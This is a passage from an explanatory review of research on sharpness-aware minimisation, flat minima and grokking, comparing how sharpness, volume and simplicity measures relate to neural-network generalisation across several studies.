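Fan and colleagues found that combining SAM with AdamW led to minima with larger volumes and modestly higher test accuracy than AdamW alone. The table gives the accuracies for the fully connected MNIST network, with plain SGD for comparison. The last column is the exponent $\alpha$ from the power law for the radius.

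| Training method | Accuracy with 60 images | Accuracy with 60,000 images | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.5% | 97.7% | −0.18 |
| AdamW with SAM | 67.8% | 97.8% | −0.15 |
| SGD | 68.1% | 97.9% | −0.14 |

SAM raised accuracy by 0.3 points when Fan and colleagues trained on 60 images, and by 0.1 points when they trained on the full set. Adding the other 59,940 images raised accuracy by 30 points with every method they used. Even the 0.3-point gain is hard to attribute to flatness, because SGD was slightly more accurate than SAM although its minima were generally smaller than AdamW's. Differences this small may also be due to chance.

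SAM and more data both improve accuracy, but SAM leads to larger-volume minima in the landscape of a given dataset, while more data leads to smaller ones. Volume still shrinks as the dataset grows when models are trained with SAM. By the fitted exponents, a thousandfold increase in data reduces the radius to 36% of its original value with SAM and 28% without it.

A better version of SAM probably couldn't find the 60,000-image solution from 60 images. In the loss landscape of the 60 images, that solution is much sharper than the one that training on them finds, so a search for flatness should move away from it. Fan and colleagues measured only random directions, and the ranking might differ along the gradient, which SAM follows. But their results give no evidence that SAM closes any noticeable part of the gap.

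SAM raised accuracy most on the swiss roll with little training data. Fan and colleagues suspect that ordinary training on this task often ends at small minima because they are so numerous. If so, SAM could improve on it by favouring large individual minima. The researchers also found larger differences between SAM and AdamW in settings where AdamW's results varied more between random seeds. SAM seems to help most when training on the same data can end at minima of quite different quality, which was mostly not the case on MNIST.

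### Whether flatness is the reason

SAM's gains would support the flat minima hypothesis if flatness caused them. One reason to doubt this is that when Mason-Williams and colleagues increased $\rho$, their networks became more accurate but also sharper, as measured by relative flatness. Another is that SAM computes each uphill step from a small group of examples, so what it flattens may not be the average loss over all examples. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) describes small groups as essential to the improvement. Suppose that increasing a weight raises the loss on one example and lowers it on another by the same amount. The average loss is then level in that direction, but SAM applied to one example at a time uses losses that each have a slope.

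In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked separately whether all the flattest minima generalise and whether SAM finds one that does. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 100 examples. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They used SAM with one example per step because earlier theory shows that this version favours a small trace among interpolating solutions.

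| Network | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant that a hidden unit adds to its weighted input. For networks without bias terms, Wen and colleagues proved that the expected error of the flattest solutions is at most $d/n$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of examples. In these networks, a small trace keeps the total size of the weights small, which limits what the network can represent. Batch normalisation rescales each hidden unit by its typical size over the training set. The proof for networks with batch normalisation requires a specially structured training set, but SAM did well in the experiment without one.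 The four hidden units with the largest weights had learned almost exactly the combinations $\pm x_1\pm x_2$, from which the product $x_1x_2$ can be computed.

Adding bias terms lets a network memorise. A hidden unit can pick out one training example if its weights are the example's 30 numbers and its bias is −29. When the input matches that example, the weighted sum is 30 and the unit outputs 1. Any other input differs in at least one place, so its sum is at most 28 and the unit outputs 0. With 100 such units, the network can return the right answer for all 100 training examples and zero for the remaining billion or so possible inputs. A unit without a bias can't be this selective, because it responds to either an input or its exact opposite whenever the weighted sum isn't zero.

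This memorising network is as flat as any solution can be. Under squared error, no interpolating solution to this task can have a trace below $4\sqrt{31}\approx22.3$. With suitably scaled weights, both the memorising network and a network with four active units that computes $x_1x_2$ correctly for every input reach that value, so the trace does not distinguish them.

In the network with bias terms, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. In the network with layer normalisation, which divides the hidden layer's outputs by their overall size, the flattest minima again include both memorising and correct solutions, yet SAM generalised almost perfectly. It did so even when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first layer's weights to stop SAM from reducing sharpness merely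 by enlarging them.

Something other than the trace must therefore determine which of the equally flat solutions SAM finds, and Wen and colleagues don't identify it. Their task is artificial and their networks are tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how often each case occurs in practice. But they do show that flatness alone can't explain SAM's success in every network.

### Two ways to become flatter

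Singh and colleagues traced SAM's failure in language modelling to the way it reduces sharpness. They split the Hessian into two parts. Let $J_i$ be the derivatives of the network's output scores on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, $p_i$ its predicted probabilities, $y_i$ the correct answer written as a list of zeros and a single one, and $f_k$ the score for class $k$. Then

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top\bigl[\operatorname{Diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\bigr]J_i+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k(p_{ik}-y_{ik})\,\nabla^2 f_k(x_i).$$

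The matrix in square brackets, which also appears in the last-layer formula for relative flatness, shrinks as predictions become more confident, even if they are wrong. The second part shrinks when the predictions get closer to the correct answers, or when the scores depend more linearly on the parameters.

The researchers measured how much each part contributes to SAM's push towards lower sharpness. In vision Transformers, the two contributions were similar in size for most of training, while in language models the confidence part made up nearly all of the push. The two parts also tended to conflict, so lowering sharpness through confidence could make the other part worse.

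They then changed the algorithm to Functional-SAM, which takes the derivatives of the scores at the shifted parameters, as SAM does, but takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores at the original parameters. This removes most of the push towards confidence. A second change adapts the uphill step to the different scales of the parameters, as AdamW does with its own steps. Models trained with both changes did better than those trained with AdamW, at sizes up to more than a billion parameters. However, the comparison used equal numbers of steps, and AdamW could have taken about twice as many with the same computation.

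This supports the case for flatness more than Wen and colleagues' results do, because it suggests that some ways of reducing sharpness help generalisation and others don't. But it also means that a lower sharpness value doesn't show whether anything useful has changed.

### The features that SAM favours

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, looked beyond sharpness to what networks learn from images in which two features both predict the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. SGD tends to learn whichever feature is easier and neglect the other.

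The researchers measured how well a network had learned each feature by training a new last layer on a balanced dataset in which the two features were unrelated. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the easier feature was hair colour and the harder one was gender. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowered the error on the harder feature from 20.9% to 15.1% and on the easier one from 10.9% to 8.7%, while ordinary test error fell only from 4.7% to 4.3%. On Waterbirds, the error on the harder feature fell from 21.8% to 19.7%, which is about as large as the variation between runs.

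Springer and colleagues derive two effects from the SAM update itself. First, SAM spreads influence more evenly across the training examples. An example's influence on the parameters is roughly proportional to the probability the network still assigns to wrong answers, so an example with a probability of 0.5 for the right label has about 50 times the influence of one with 0.99. If SAM's uphill step lowers the log-odds of the right label by 2 for both, the ratio falls to about 13. Second, SAM slows further learning of features the network has already learned well, which leaves more opportunity to learn the harder ones.

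Neither effect depends on the final minimum being flat. Springer and colleagues designed their account to explain why SAM helps on data unlike the training set, and it fits best there. They present it as an addition to explanations of ordinary test accuracy.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SAM also makes a layer's features simpler, in that fewer independent directions are needed to capture 99% of their variation. For a layer halfway through one vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, the number was 412 with standard training and 346 with SAM. In a simple two-layer network, they found that this reduction happened because SAM switched off many of the hidden units altogether.

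These simpler features look more like a side effect of SAM than the source of its better accuracy, for two reasons. As $\rho$ increased, the number of directions kept falling, while test error fell at first and then rose again. And when the researchers reduced the number of directions by other means, generalisation on natural data did not improve.

SAM's resistance to wrong labels may have a separate cause. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Baek and colleagues that attributes it to a limit SAM places on the network's Jacobian, the derivatives of its outputs. A network whose outputs respond less sharply has more trouble fitting one mislabelled picture among many similar, correctly labelled ones. This explanation resembles the wide-margin argument for flat minima, and it would explain why SAM gains much more on CIFAR10 with corrupted labels than on MNIST with clean ones.

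## What grokking shows about flatness and volume

SAM changes more than flatness, so its accuracy gains don't isolate the effect of flatness. Grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, offers another test because a single training run passes through two very different solutions. Power and colleagues first described it in networks that learned small arithmetic tables, and modular addition has become the standard example.

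In addition modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 gives 13, and there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training sum right but does badly on the others, which suggests that it has memorised the answers. Its test accuracy later rises to nearly 100%, often after tens or hundreds of thousands more steps. Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of such a network and found that it added numbers by combining waves, which is a general rule rather than a stored table.

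In grokking, the memorising and generalising solutions fit the same training set, so both are minima of the same loss landscape. They also come from the same run, so extra data or a different training procedure cannot explain a difference in flatness between them. This makes it easier to separate three claims about flatness: that it is necessary, so no sharp solution generalises; that it is sufficient, so every flat solution generalises; and that it only makes the transition from memorising to generalising happen sooner.

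### Volume falls while test accuracy rises

Fan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on about 33% of the data for addition modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the volume of the minimum shrank considerably. The volume fell steadily, even during the long period before test accuracy began to rise.

The flat minima and volume hypotheses together suggest a landscape with many small minima that generalise badly and a few large ones that generalise well. Training might wander between minima until it settled in a large one, so volume would start low and rise with test accuracy. Fan and colleagues saw the opposite. They think their results fit earlier work in which the network progresses steadily while test accuracy stays level, first building the parts that compute the rule and finally removing what it had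 memorised.

They count this as evidence against the flat minima hypothesis, because the smaller minimum generalised better, and as consistent with the volume hypothesis, because training found the larger minimum first. The second conclusion is less convincing. A preference for large minima can explain why the network memorises early, but not why it later leaves a large minimum for a smaller one with about the same training loss. Either something else drives the later change, such as AdamW gradually shrinking the weights, or the small minima are so numerous that together they have more volume than the large ones. As in the other experiments, the estimate is better evidence of a sharper minimum than of a smaller volume.

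### Relative flatness improves at the transition

Han and colleagues used a different measure of flatness, relative flatness in the last layer. They trained a two-layer Transformer on half of the sums for a million steps with strong weight decay. By this measure, the network stayed sharp while it was memorising, then became much flatter near the point where test accuracy began to rise.

Han and colleagues compared flatness with neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples from one class gather tightly around their average. This clustering began during memorisation, so it was a worse sign than flatness of when generalisation would start. It was also unnecessary for generalisation, since an image network trained with a penalty on clustering classified new pictures just as well and remained flat.

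Representativeness, the other proposed condition for good generalisation, improved as test accuracy started to rise. The training sums stayed the same, but the features the network computed from them changed. A fixed dataset can therefore become more representative during training.

Flatness and accuracy might improve together because both depend on some third thing, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore intervened, training networks on

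$$L_{\text{sharp}}=L-c\,\kappa,$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, $\kappa$ is relative flatness and $c$ sets the strength of the push. Since a high $\kappa$ means a sharp solution, the second term rewards sharpness. They used this loss on tasks that don't normally show grokking: CIFAR10, a 100-class version of ImageNet, and SST-5, in which a language model sorts sentences into five classes by sentiment.

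| Task and network | Validation accuracy, ordinary training | Validation accuracy, pushed towards sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 78% | 60% |
| ImageNet-100, vision Transformer | 43% | 38% |
| SST-5, TinyBERT | 44% | 38% |
| SST-5, DistilGPT2 | 45% | 37% |

All these networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy. When Han and colleagues removed the extra term partway through training, validation accuracy recovered and the networks became flatter. In the CIFAR10 network, $\kappa$ fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, though elsewhere they call it "potentially necessary".

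The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because other settings changed at the same time. On CIFAR10, the learning rate also rose from 0.01 to 0.1 and then fell gradually, and weight decay was added. These changes were meant to help the network escape from the sharp solution, but any of them could have improved accuracy by itself.

Their additional experiments also count against the claim that flatness is necessary for generalisation. With a tenth of the push, the CIFAR10 network was still sharp by their measure, but its validation accuracy was only slightly below the 78% reached by ordinary training. A sharp network can therefore generalise almost as well as a flat one on the same data.

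### How unsure the sharp networks were

The reported values of $\kappa$ suggest another explanation for the drop in accuracy. Han and colleagues calculated them with the shortcut $B=\|W\|^2\|h\|^2(1-\|p\|^2)$, where $W$ holds the last layer's weights, $h$ the features and $p$ the predicted probabilities. To keep training stable on CIFAR10, they fixed the length of $h$ at 1 and capped the size of $W$ at 50. With ten classes, $1-\|p\|^2$ is at most 0.9, which it reaches when every class has the same probability. $B$ therefore could not exceed $2{,}500\times0.9=2{,}250$. The reported value was 2,210, or 98% of this limit. On ImageNet-100, where the cap was 150, the limit was 22,275 and the reported value was 22,213.

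Training for sharpness seems to have driven the weights to their cap and made the predictions nearly as uncertain as possible. The right label still had the highest probability on almost every training example, but not by much. The real predictions may have been somewhat more confident than these figures imply, because Han and colleagues used softened probabilities in the extra term and may have used them for the measurements too. Even so, the ordinary training loss must have been well above zero, so these networks were not at minima in the sense used here. Their poor accuracy may come from training them to make uncertain predictions, not from sharpness itself.

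### Flat networks that never grok

Pushing networks towards sharp solutions tests whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) tests whether flatness is sufficient by pushing networks towards flat solutions with SAM.

Harwani trained Transformers with one or two layers to add modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the number pairs as training data. The networks were trained with weight decay, SAM, both, or neither, using five random seeds for each setting and nine values of SAM's search distance $\rho$. A network counted as grokked once it got more than 99% of both the training and the validation sums right.

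None of the 200 networks trained without weight decay grokked, including the 180 trained with SAM. Of the 200 trained with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% grokked. The table gives averages for the one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 97. For both sharpness measures, a higher value means a sharper solution.

| Training | Runs that grokked | Epochs needed | Validation accuracy | Relative flatness (bound) | Largest eigenvalue |
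|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | – | 26% | 26.8 | 0.0017 |
| SAM alone, $\rho=0.4$ | 0 of 5 | – | 31% | 0.13 | 0.00002 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | 99.9% | 15.2 | 0.16 |
| Both, $\rho=1$ | 5 of 5 | 2,798 | 100% | 741 | 0.73 |

The SAM-only network in the second row was the flattest of the four by both measures, yet it got only 31% of the new sums right. Flatness in this sense is therefore not sufficient for generalisation. The networks in the last row were the sharpest by both measures and generalised perfectly, so flatness doesn't seem necessary either.

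Networks trained with weight decay alone were flatter than the unregularised ones by relative flatness, but about 90 times as sharp by the largest eigenvalue. The difference in relative flatness is unreliable because that measure varied so much between runs. Still, a researcher who looked only at relative flatness could see grokked networks as flatter, as Han and colleagues did, even though they were sharper by the largest eigenvalue.

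The two-layer results are harder to use. With weight decay alone, the average largest eigenvalue was 59,100 for addition modulo 113. All five of these networks had passed 99% validation accuracy at some point, but Harwani reports an average of 88%. Some had apparently got worse by the end of training, when Harwani measured sharpness, so they may no longer have been at minima.

### Does flatness speed up grokking?

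SAM did make networks with weight decay grok sooner. The best value of $\rho$ for each setting gave these improvements over weight decay alone:

| Task | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 4.0 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| Addition modulo 113 | 3.4 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast |

These figures are in epochs. SAM needs two gradients per step, so the saving in computation is only about half as large, and there was little or none for the two-layer networks.

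Harwani also reports faster training on images and text, but the thresholds for success were often low. On IMDb, where a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, it only had to reach 54% accuracy. Reaching such a threshold sooner is weak evidence about grokking.

It is also unclear whether SAM speeds up grokking by making networks flatter. Harwani argues that it does, because the speed-up grew with $\rho$ until SAM could no longer increase flatness. For the one-layer network and addition modulo 97, the largest eigenvalue fell from 1.68 at $\rho=0.4$ to 0.73 at $\rho=1$, where grokking was fastest. But at $\rho=0.05$ the largest eigenvalue was only 0.05, and grokking was just twice as fast as with weight decay alone. Networks trained with weight decay alone were also flatter at the end of training than those that grokked fastest. SAM may have moved the network through flatter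 regions during training, but measurements at the end can't show this.

### Equal traces and unequal weights

To explain why weight decay matters and flatness doesn't, Harwani constructs a memorising and a generalising solution that are equally flat as measured by the trace of the Hessian. Wen and colleagues had already shown that such pairs exist. Harwani extends this work by comparing the sizes of the weights.

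In a smaller version of Wen and colleagues' task, each input is a list of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is still the product of the first two. The training set contains 50 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units with bias terms, and an output weight scales each unit's output.

1. The memorising solution has one unit for each training example, as in Wen and colleagues' memorising network. The unit's weights are the ten numbers in the example, its bias is −9, and its output weight is the right answer. It outputs 1 on its own example and zero on any other input, so the network is right on all 50 training examples and returns zero for the other 974 inputs.

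2. The generalising solution has four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. A unit's first two weights match its combination, its other weights are zero, its bias is −1, and its output weight is the product of the two numbers. Only the unit with the right combination is active, with output $2-1=1$, so the network is right on all 1,024 inputs.

3. With squared error, the trace of the Hessian at an interpolating solution is the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. In both networks exactly one unit is active on each example. Its output weight contributes 1 to the squared length, its ten input weights contribute 10, and its bias contributes 1. The trace is 12 for both.

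4. The sum of the squared weights and biases is very different. Each memorising unit contributes $10+81+1=92$, which makes 4,600 for 50 units. Each generalising unit contributes $2+1+1=4$, which makes 16 for four.

Weight decay therefore strongly favours the generalising solution, whereas the trace can't distinguish between the two. Each new training example adds 92 to the squared size of the memorising solution and nothing to that of the generalising one. Some generalising solutions are larger. One that has a separate unit for every combination of the first five numbers has 32 units and a squared size of 704. The memorising solution is smaller than this with up to seven training examples and larger with eight or more.

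Other measures of flatness do separate the two solutions, but they rate the memorising one as flatter. Each memorised example has its own unit, so the curvature is spread evenly over 50 directions and the largest eigenvalue is $12/50=0.24$. In the generalising network, many examples share a unit and their gradients partly line up. At least one of the four combinations must occur in 13 or more of the 50 examples, so the largest eigenvalue is at least $4\times13/50=1.04$. By this measure the generalising solution is more than four times as sharp, which agrees with what Harwani found in the one-layer Transformers.

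### When a memorised solution becomes unstable

The construction may also explain why SAM helps only when there is weight decay. Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights and bias by a number $r$ and dividing its output weight by $r$ doesn't change what the network computes. The figures above are for $r=1$. Weight decay would shift the memorising solution towards the $r$ that makes its weights smallest, about 0.32. At that value, its squared size falls from 4,600 to about 950, but its largest eigenvalue rises from 0.24 to 2.1.

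Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue $\ell$ is below $2/\eta$. Under a common approximation, SAM behaves as though the eigenvalue were $\ell(1+\gamma\ell)$, where $\gamma$ grows with $\rho$. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.9, which makes the limit 2.2, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. At $r=1$, the memorising solution is stable under both methods. At $r=0.32$, $\ell$ is 2.1, so the solution is still stable under gradient descent. Under SAM, the effective eigenvalue is 2.5, which is above the limit, so the network can't stay there.

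In this account, weight decay makes the memorising solution more fragile, and SAM forces the network out of it earlier than gradient descent would. Without weight decay, the solution may never become fragile enough for SAM to matter. This account fits the experiments, but the theorem covers only the memorising solution. The generalising solution has an even larger top eigenvalue at $r=1$, so SAM may not settle there after leaving the memorising one. Harwani also says that the thresholds need not carry over to Transformers or to the usual classification loss.

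### The account from singular learning theory

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from one low-loss basin to another with a lower local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Their free-energy formula favours the second basin when the training losses are equal. The formula describes what happens as the dataset grows, but grokking takes place on a fixed dataset, so the formula doesn't determine when gradient descent will make the move, and the researchers studied the timing by experiment.

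They trained a two-layer network with hidden units that square their inputs on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimate of $\lambda$, which used only the training data, rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy increased and training accuracy stayed the same. Validation accuracy improved as the network moved towards a basin where more parameter settings have a loss close to the minimum.

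The trace of the Hessian followed the same course as $\lambda$ until accuracy levelled off, then began to rise while $\lambda$ continued to fall. Cullen and colleagues think that weight decay was still simplifying the network, leaving fewer directions that affect its outputs but making the loss steeper in those that remain. If so, a network can become sharper and simpler, in the sense of a lower $\lambda$, without changing its answers.

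The measurements support this account better than the formulas do. For a memorising network whose first layer hardly changes, Cullen and colleagues derive a $\lambda$ between $\tfrac12p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac12pK$, where $p$ is the modulus and $K$ the number of hidden units. For a network that has learned useful features, they derive $\tfrac12K(3p-1)$. With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, as in the experiment, $\lambda$ is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising network and about 80,900 for the generalising one. Taken at face value, these formulas imply that $\lambda$ rises during grokking.

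The comparison isn't quite fair, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed and so leaves out that layer's parameters. Cullen and colleagues also say that the generalising value is only a reference for a typical network. If the trained network behaves as though it had fewer distinct hidden units, $\lambda$ is proportionally lower. The network would have to behave like one with at most 343 units for $\lambda$ to fall below the upper memorising value. Cullen and colleagues confirmed that the final $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, but they only observed its fall during grokking and their theory doesn't derive it.

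### Why the measurements disagree

The four experiments measured different things in different networks.

| Experiment | Network | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One hidden layer | Volume, all parameters | Becomes steadily sharper |
| Han and colleagues | Two-layer Transformer | Relative flatness, last layer | Becomes flatter as accuracy rises |
| Harwani | One-layer Transformers | Largest eigenvalue, all parameters | Grokked networks sharper than memorising ones |
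| Cullen and colleagues | Two layers with squared activation | Hessian trace, all parameters | Flatter as accuracy rises, sharper afterwards |

Timing may account for part of the disagreement. Harwani measured sharpness only at the end of training, when, according to Cullen and colleagues, the network may already have become sharper again. Han and colleagues based their conclusion on the change at the transition, where the trace also fell. Timing can't explain Fan and colleagues' results, however, because the volume was already falling before test accuracy rose and kept falling during the rise.

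The choice of layer may also matter. Relative flatness in the last layer doesn't cover the earlier weights, which compute its input features. A grokked network might have well-separated features, and so a flat last layer, while the weights that produce those features have to be quite exact. The volume estimate includes all the weights and depends mostly on the directions in which the network tolerates the least change, so it would then indicate a sharp minimum.

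Another problem is that these measures depend on the network's confidence. Han and colleagues proved that, once neural collapse is complete, relative flatness $\kappa$ falls towards zero as the last layer's weights grow. With ten classes and class averages at distance 1 from their centre, their upper limit on $\kappa$ is 1.5 when the weights are ten times as large as the class averages and 0.00009 when they are twenty times as large. The larger weights make the network more confident without changing its classifications.

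This probably affects Harwani's comparison too. Without weight decay, a network that fits its training set can keep becoming more confident, and SAM can encourage this, as Singh and colleagues found in language models. The SAM-only networks may therefore look extremely flat mainly because they are very confident about the sums they have memorised, an effect that weight decay would limit. If so, the experiments still show that low sharpness isn't sufficient for generalisation, but they are weaker evidence that grokked solutions are sharp in a way that confidence doesn't explain.

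Harwani tried to correct for scale by dividing the largest eigenvalue by the squared size of the weights. Relative flatness multiplies by it instead, which makes rescaling cancel out. For the one-layer networks and addition modulo 97, the choice hardly matters, because the squared sizes implied by Harwani's averages differ by less than a factor of six between the kinds of training, while the eigenvalues differ by factors of up to tens of thousands. But neither correction removes the effect of confidence. A fairer comparison would standardise the output scores first, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did for image classifiers.

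Han and colleagues also used stronger weight decay, setting it to 1.0, while Fan and colleagues used PyTorch's AdamW default of 0.01. Strong weight decay lowers the relative flatness bound directly, because the bound contains the squared size of the last layer's weights. Some of the improvement that Han and colleagues saw could therefore come from smaller weights. Tracking all four measures in the same network would show how much each of these differences matters.

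### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a proposal by Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) that treats grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass. A glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to reach their most stable arrangement, and afterwards it changes very slowly. In the analogy, each parameter setting is a state of the material, and the training loss is the energy of that state. Rapid early training leaves the network stuck in a memorising state. Further training lets it relax towards equilibrium, the state with the highest entropy, which here means the largest total volume.

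On this view, generalising solutions have more total volume than memorising ones, and grokking fits the volume hypothesis because training eventually reaches them. Fan and colleagues found that the volume around the trained network shrinks, but the view can still be true because entropy measures the total volume of all solutions of a kind. It would explain why training leaves a large minimum for a small one, provided that the small generalising minima are numerous enough.

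The proposal also raises a problem for explanations based on weight size. Harwani reports that Zhang, Shang and colleagues used the WanD optimiser to find generalising solutions with much larger weights than those at which networks grok under AdamW. Generalisation therefore does not require small weights, and Harwani limits the claim about weight decay to AdamW and SAM.

Two findings fit the analogy less well. None of the 20 networks that Harwani trained without SAM or weight decay grokked, although a network that relaxes towards the largest volume should eventually grok without either. The experiment may have been too short. *The Grokked Illusion* also found a difference between high-entropy networks and those trained with AdamW, which we would not expect if grokking under AdamW ended in the typical high-entropy state.

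### Simple but sharp

If grokked solutions are sharp, flatness can't explain why they generalise. Fan and colleagues suggest that these solutions generalise because they are simple. A network can have a short description without being flat. For example, 97 weights that follow a cosine wave may each need several digits of precision, so none of them can move far without raising the loss, but a short formula generates them all.

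As evidence that grokked networks are simple, they cite DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, who estimated how many bits a network's description needs at each point in training. Compressing the raw weights doesn't work well, because most of their digits are random noise left over from the start of training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore look for a coarser set of weights $\hat\theta$ that satisfies

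$$|L(\theta)-L(\hat\theta)|<\epsilon,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $L$ for the training loss, and take the size of the compressed file for $\hat\theta$. The files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

The description became longer as the networks memorised and shorter as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation kept their long descriptions and never generalised. DeMoss and colleagues found the rise and fall in length for every $\epsilon$ they tried.

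Other measures of simplicity give similar results. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) uses a count related to the number of different linear functions that a network applies to different inputs. While the network was becoming simpler, this count fell in proportion to the test loss, whereas the size of the weights had a complicated relation to the test loss. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity drop together when networks grok modular arithmetic.

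It is less certain that the same solutions are sharp. DeMoss and colleagues discard any detail in the weights that isn't needed to keep the training loss low, which is close to measuring how far the weights can move before the loss rises. A shorter description by this method could therefore partly reflect a flatter solution. Their regularisation method also adds random noise to every weight at each training step, which favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change. Fan and colleagues trained the networks they found to be sharp without this noise. To establish that a grokked solution is both simple and sharp, researchers would need to measure description length and volume in the same network.
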